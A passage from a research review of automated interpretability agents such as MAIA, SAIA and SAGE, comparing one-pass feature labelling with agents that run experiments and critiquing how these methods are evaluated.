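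They first used a standard statistical method to pick the 50 most informative of the 512 units in the final layer. MAIA then examined each one and had to decide whether it responded to a single breed in every setting. It typically generated all four breeds against various backgrounds and checked the activations. It kept 22 units. The researchers retrained the last step of the classifier on those units alone, still using data with the misleading backgrounds, and Rott Shaham and colleagues compared the result with other ways of choosing units:

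| Units used | Number of units | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All units, original classifier | 512 | 0.731 |
| Statistical selection | 50 | 0.779 |
| Statistical selection | 22 | 0.757 |
| Random choice from the 50 | 22 | 0.705 |
| Chosen by MILAN's labels | 23 | 0.786 |
| Chosen by GPT-4V's one-pass labels | 23 | 0.690 |
| Chosen by MAIA | 22 | 0.837 |
| Statistical selection with balanced data | 22 | 0.865 |

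Balanced data, in which breeds and backgrounds are not linked, gave the best result, but MAIA came close without using such data. GPT-4V did much worse when it labeled in one pass than when it ran experiments as part of MAIA, which is the study's strongest evidence that experiments help. For example, if all of a unit's exemplars show corgis on beaches, an agent can generate an image of a corgi in the snow to test whether the beach matters.

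The comparison still favours MAIA in two ways. The researchers asked MAIA whether each unit depended on the background and told it which five settings the classifier had seen, though not which breed appeared in which setting. For the one-pass methods, they instead kept every unit whose label mentioned dogs but not backgrounds. MAIA also generated its test images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, while the dataset was made with version 1.4, so the test images probably looked much like the classifier's training data. An auditor of a medical image classifier might have no generator that could produce realistic scans.

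In a more exploratory test, the researchers treated a class score of ResNet-152 as if it were a unit's activation, and asked MAIA to find images of that class to which the classifier gave low scores. For "labrador retriever", according to MIT CSAIL, MAIA found that the classifier was likely to misclassify black labradors. MAIA found no such pattern for some other classes, including "flagpole". Rott Shaham and colleagues say the test revealed only broad categories of failure, and they don't report how many of the suspected biases were real or how many MAIA missed.

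### Faulty images and hasty conclusions

Some of MAIA's mistakes come from its tools. Stable Diffusion sometimes attaches a property to the wrong object or draws a flag when asked for a flagpole without one. InstructPix2Pix may remove the wrong thing or change too much of the picture. If MAIA asks for a man without a tie and gets a man with one, a high activation can make it seem that the tie doesn't matter. The researchers had MAIA request replacements, such as a plain shirt in place of a bow tie, instead of removals, which reduced these errors but could not eliminate them.

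Other mistakes come from poor reasoning. Rott Shaham and colleagues found that MAIA is prone to confirmation bias, sometimes accepting its first hypothesis too readily, and that it draws conclusions from very few images. In one run, it generated an underwater scene that activated the unit more than any of the exemplars had. It then stopped experimenting and wrote a label that fitted that one picture, without checking whether the unit responded to something more general.

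The researchers' instructions may contribute to this. One is to "only update your hypotheses if image activation values are higher than previous experiments". This rule probably keeps MAIA focused on what activates the unit most, but taken literally it excludes some of the best evidence. Suppose MAIA's hypothesis is that a unit responds to neckties, and a necktie on a shop display produces no activation. That result is a reason to consider whether the tie has to be around someone's neck, but under the rule MAIA would keep its hypothesis. Another instruction, in the log, is to continue while activations are below a threshold set with the exemplars, so MAIA may treat a single image with high activation as a reason to stop. The researchers did not test other instructions, so the size of the effect is unknown.

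Predictive evaluation may not catch the resulting errors, because images that match an overly narrow label can still strongly activate the unit. The label's score drops only if the pool contains other images that activate the unit and GPT-4 picks them as neutral.

MAIA also depends on a capable model. Rott Shaham and colleagues found that freely available alternatives performed much worse than GPT-4V. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), a later comparison of labelling methods, ran MAIA with the newer GPT-4o and still got no description on the first attempt for about 10 units in a ResNet and 20 in a vision transformer. The paper also tried three open models with 7 to 19 billion parameters. These wrote code that did not run, lost track of the images when the prompt was long, and accepted only one image at a time. All three are small models from 2024, so their failures are weak evidence about the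 open models of late 2026.

Rott Shaham and colleagues conclude that MAIA needs a person to supervise it and catch its mistakes. Supervision matters most when MAIA finds nothing wrong with a vision model, because the model may still have flaws that MAIA missed by not trying the right images.

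## Whether running experiments improves explanations: tests from 2025 and 2026

Rott Shaham and colleagues found that MAIA tends to accept its first hypothesis too readily. A later agent, SAIA, must test its conclusion on fresh images before it stops, and it starts again if the conclusion fails. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) gives SAIA a narrower task than MAIA's. The agent receives a model that detects a certain object and must find out what else in the picture the model relies on. A vase detector, for instance, may rely on flowers in the vase.

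### Making the agent test its own conclusion

SAIA runs on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and starts much as MAIA does, with exemplars and with images that it generates or edits. When it reaches a conclusion, a separate copy of Claude writes ten image prompts that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten that should score low. All twenty include the object that the detector is meant to find. If the detector's average scores for the two sets are too close, SAIA receives the images and scores and begins a new round of experiments. In one run, it concluded that a teddy bear detector gave higher scores to bears in educational settings. The test images with the highest scores showed a child playing with the bear, so SAIA revised its hypothesis. SAIA can run up to ten rounds but usually stops after two to four.

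To check SAIA's answers, the researchers built 130 detectors with 18 kinds of planted dependencies. Each detector combines an object detector with a second model that detects an attribute. One gives its normal score to a bird on a beach and a reduced score to a bird anywhere else. Others depend on the object's colour or material, or on the age or gender of the person using it. Some dependencies are hard to guess because they contradict common associations. For example, one suit detector gives higher scores when the wearer is a woman.

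Li and colleagues measured how well each description predicted whether the detector would give a new image a high or a low score. They compared SAIA with a one-pass method modelled on MILAN, with a MAIA-style agent that had the same tools and language model but no self-test, and with the best description from ten such agents. SAIA's score rose over successive rounds and ended above all three. The measure favours SAIA because it closely resembles the test SAIA uses to decide when to stop. But SAIA also beat the group of ten, which had a similar advantage because the researchers used the same measure to pick its best description.

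SAIA's lead was smaller when GPT-4 compared the descriptions with the true dependency. For strong dependencies, GPT-4 preferred SAIA's description in 59% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the competing method, where 50% would mean no preference. SAIA led the one-pass method and the MAIA-style agent by about the same margin, so experiments without a self-test may have added little.

The benefit was clearest on ten further detectors that depend on two attributes. Five respond only when both are present, for example to a bench that is wooden and on a beach. SAIA identified both attributes for four of these five. The other five respond when either attribute is present, and SAIA identified both attributes for only one of them. The MAIA-style agent did not identify both attributes for any of the ten.

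The self-test can miss alternatives for the same reason MAIA's predictive evaluation can. If SAIA concludes that a detector prefers wooden benches, it may pass its own test without trying a metal bench on a beach. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because SAIA found neither attribute for three of the five detectors.

Li and colleagues also checked some of SAIA's findings on real photographs, which MAIA's predictive evaluation does not use. SAIA had concluded that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Pedestrians scored an average of 0.54 with a crosswalk and 0.33 without one in generated images, and 0.49 and 0.07 in photographs. SAIA had also found that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers, but this effect was weaker, with a gap of 0.05 in generated images and 0.02 in photographs. Photographs with and without a crosswalk may differ in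 other ways, such as how close the pedestrians are, so the large gap for YOLOv8 may not be due to the crosswalk alone.

### Experiments on features of language models

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared one-pass labelling with running experiments, using features from sparse autoencoders trained on language models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few patterns from a list of thousands. Each pattern is a feature and, like a unit, it has an activation on every token. Each feature is meant to represent a single concept, though many still respond to several.

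The SAGE agent shows GPT-5 the ten texts that activate a feature most and asks for four possible explanations. GPT-5 then writes sentences to test each explanation, checks how strongly they activate the feature, and accepts, rejects or revises the explanation. For one feature, the one-pass description was negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and narrowed the description to "can't".

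GPT-5 also wrote the one-pass explanations from the same exemplars, following the procedure of Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues such features. The researchers sampled ten features from each of four layers in three models and scored the explanations on two measures. For generative accuracy, a language model writes new sentences from the explanation alone, and the score is the share that activate the feature to at least half of its highest activation in the exemplars. Predictive accuracy is a measure similar to OpenAI's 2023 simulator score and uses held-out text. The table gives averages over the four layers, calculated for this report from the published results.

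| Model | Generative: one pass | Generative: SAGE | Predictive: one pass | Predictive: SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Generative accuracy improved in all 12 combinations of model and layer. The largest gain, from 0.12 to 0.67, was in the deepest layer tested in GPT-OSS-20B. Predictive accuracy improved in 11 combinations and stayed the same in one, but its average gain was 0.07, compared with 0.28 for generative accuracy.

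Generative accuracy favours SAGE because the test repeats what SAGE does during its experiments, when it writes sentences that should activate the feature and keeps the explanations that succeed. The measure also does not penalise explanations that are too narrow. If a feature responded to every negative contraction, the description "can't" could still score 1.0, because every sentence written from it would activate the feature. Predictive accuracy is the better guide, since SAGE did not write the held-out text. Still, the gain in generative accuracy reflects a real improvement. Huang and colleagues found that one-pass descriptions often cover text that does not activate the unit, and SAGE corrects such errors.

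A similar result from 2026 is weaker than it looks. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had an agent revise one-pass labels up to four times, then ranked the original label and the revisions on seven measures. Each original label competed against four revisions, so a revision would come first 80% of the time if all five were equally good. A revision came first for 79% of features when the agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet, and 64% with GPT-4o mini. With GPT-4o mini, then, the original label did better than the average revision.

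Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, compared SAGE with their own agent, DAFI, on a measure that also penalises narrow descriptions. A language model writes sentences that should activate the feature and closely related ones that should not, and the score combines the two success rates. On 100 features, DAFI scored 91.4% and SAGE 78.3%. However, DAFI's descriptions scored 82.1% before any refinement, so its first attempts beat SAGE's final descriptions. The nine-point gain from refinement is probably inflated, because DAFI revises its descriptions to raise this same score and keeps the best of up to ten rounds, which is likely to have scored highest partly by luck.

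### Six circuits on which one pass did as well

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), which three of MAIA's authors co-wrote, found no consistent benefit from experiments. The study tested an agent on circuits in language models. A circuit is a group of components that together perform a task. Many of these components are attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For example, GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier researchers had traced this ability to a circuit in which some heads detect the repeated name, some suppress it and others copy the remaining name.

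The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1 and had to describe what each component of six published circuits does. Unlike the agents in FIND, it could look inside the model. It could see which tokens a head attends to and which words the head's output favours, and it could replace a component's output with one from another prompt to see how the model's prediction changed. It made about 14 tool calls per component, over four or five rounds. In the one-pass version, Claude received results from all three kinds of experiment at once, for ten prompts, and the replacement outputs came from randomly chosen prompts.

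GPT-5 then matched each description to one of the roles that human researchers had assigned in the original papers. The agent and the one-pass version performed about equally well, and neither consistently agreed with the researchers. Haklay and colleagues argue that this kind of comparison is unreliable.

Some of the human answers are doubtful. One paper described an attention head in Pythia-160M, a small language model, as attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues tested this description on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that noticed this would lose marks for disagreeing with the paper.

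The comparison also doesn't score the agent's method. The agent tested whether its explanations held beyond the original prompts, for instance by replacing Mary and John with a company and a client, but a lucky guess would get the same score as a well-tested explanation if both matched the same published role.

The most serious problem is that Claude had memorised at least one of the answers. When the researchers asked it about the circuit for the Mary and John task without giving it any experimental results, it listed specific heads and their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorised this circuit. The memorisation was easy to miss because Claude did not mention during the analysis that it recognised the task, and most of its descriptions did not use the original paper's terms. Claude could also guess plausible roles for circuits it did not appear to have memorised.

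### The noise test and head swapping

To see whether Claude was using the experimental results at all, Haklay and colleagues corrupted them. They replaced each result for the Mary and John circuit with the mixture

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result,

where α runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (only noise). If Claude were simply reciting the published answer, noise would make little difference. In fact, accuracy fell substantially for both the agent and the one-pass version once α exceeded 0.7, so memory alone cannot explain their performance. Below that level, accuracy hardly changed. Claude may have recognised the real pattern through the noise, or its memory may have filled the gaps.

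The researchers also devised a measure that needs no human answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. For each pair of heads, they separately swapped the weights that determine where a head attends (KQ) and the weights that determine what it passes on (OV). The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is

d(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV),

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much a swap changes the model's predictions for the next token. From these distances they calculated a silhouette score for each way of grouping the heads. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when heads are close to others in their own group and far from the other groups. Haklay and colleagues report these average scores for five of the six circuits:

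| Circuit | Random groups | Experts | Agent | One pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John task, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John task, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Tracking objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both versions beat random grouping and mostly did worse than the experts. Neither was consistently better, so the tie does not depend entirely on doubtful human answers. But the measure only tests how the heads are grouped, so an agent could group them perfectly and still describe every group wrongly.

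### Why the results differ

The two main results probably differ largely because the one-pass describers received different evidence. In the SAGE comparison, the describer received only texts that strongly activated the feature, so it had no counterexamples such as SAGE's sentence with "won't". Haklay and colleagues gave their one-pass version the results of experiments, which could already rule out some wrong explanations. FIND fits this pattern, since its one-pass exemplars included words that did not activate the synthetic neuron, and GPT-4 did no better there with further experiments.

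This suggests that a one-pass describer shown some near misses as well as the strongest exemplars could be an alternative to an agent, and it would use less compute. Han and colleagues did not test this, so it is unclear how much of SAGE's advantage depends on the agent choosing its own experiments.

The studies also differ in how finely they measure success. In Haklay and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5 chose among two to seven roles per circuit, so a vague description could match the right role as easily as a precise one. That comparison could easily have missed SAGE's main advantage, which was precision.

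Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025) studied simpler systems in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*. They asked GPT-4o to identify hidden rules, such as short programs that process lists of numbers. Its performance stopped improving after about ten random examples, but it kept improving when it could choose its own queries. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the results of those same queries as fixed data, it did worse than when it had made the queries itself, which suggests that good evidence is not enough by itself. However, the fixed-data version also left out GPT-4o's written analysis between queries, so the benefit may come as much from reasoning about results one at a time as from choosing the experiments.

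Stronger models still had trouble choosing good queries. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 96 hidden systems, including ciphers, logic circuits and mechanical systems, with 10 or 20 rounds of exploration. OpenAI's o3 did best overall, scoring above 70% accuracy on most of the easy systems and around 40% on most of the hard ones. The researchers found that all the models, much like the agents in FIND, were poor at planning efficient queries and adapting them to earlier results. The leading models of late 2026 are considerably stronger than o3, a 2025 model, and may do much better.

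### The cost of experimenting

Running experiments on thousands of features is expensive. A full ten-round run of SAIA costs about $3, and Liu and colleagues report that SAGE uses about 0.8 million tokens per feature. At that rate, explaining all roughly 16,000 features in one sparse autoencoder they studied would take about 13 billion tokens. They also tried Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, with no budget limit. It scored 94.0% on 25 features, slightly more than DAFI's 91.4% on a larger set, but used over 17 times as many tokens per feature.

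One way to limit the cost is to use agents only on the features that matter for a particular task. In *ANYBOTTLE*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) reduce a large collection of features to the few dozen that a classifier needs, few enough to name affordably with an agent like MAIA, which they consider too costly for a full collection. They recommend that a person check the names, partly because a classifier may use a correctly named feature for the wrong reason, as when it relies on a misleading cue in its training data.
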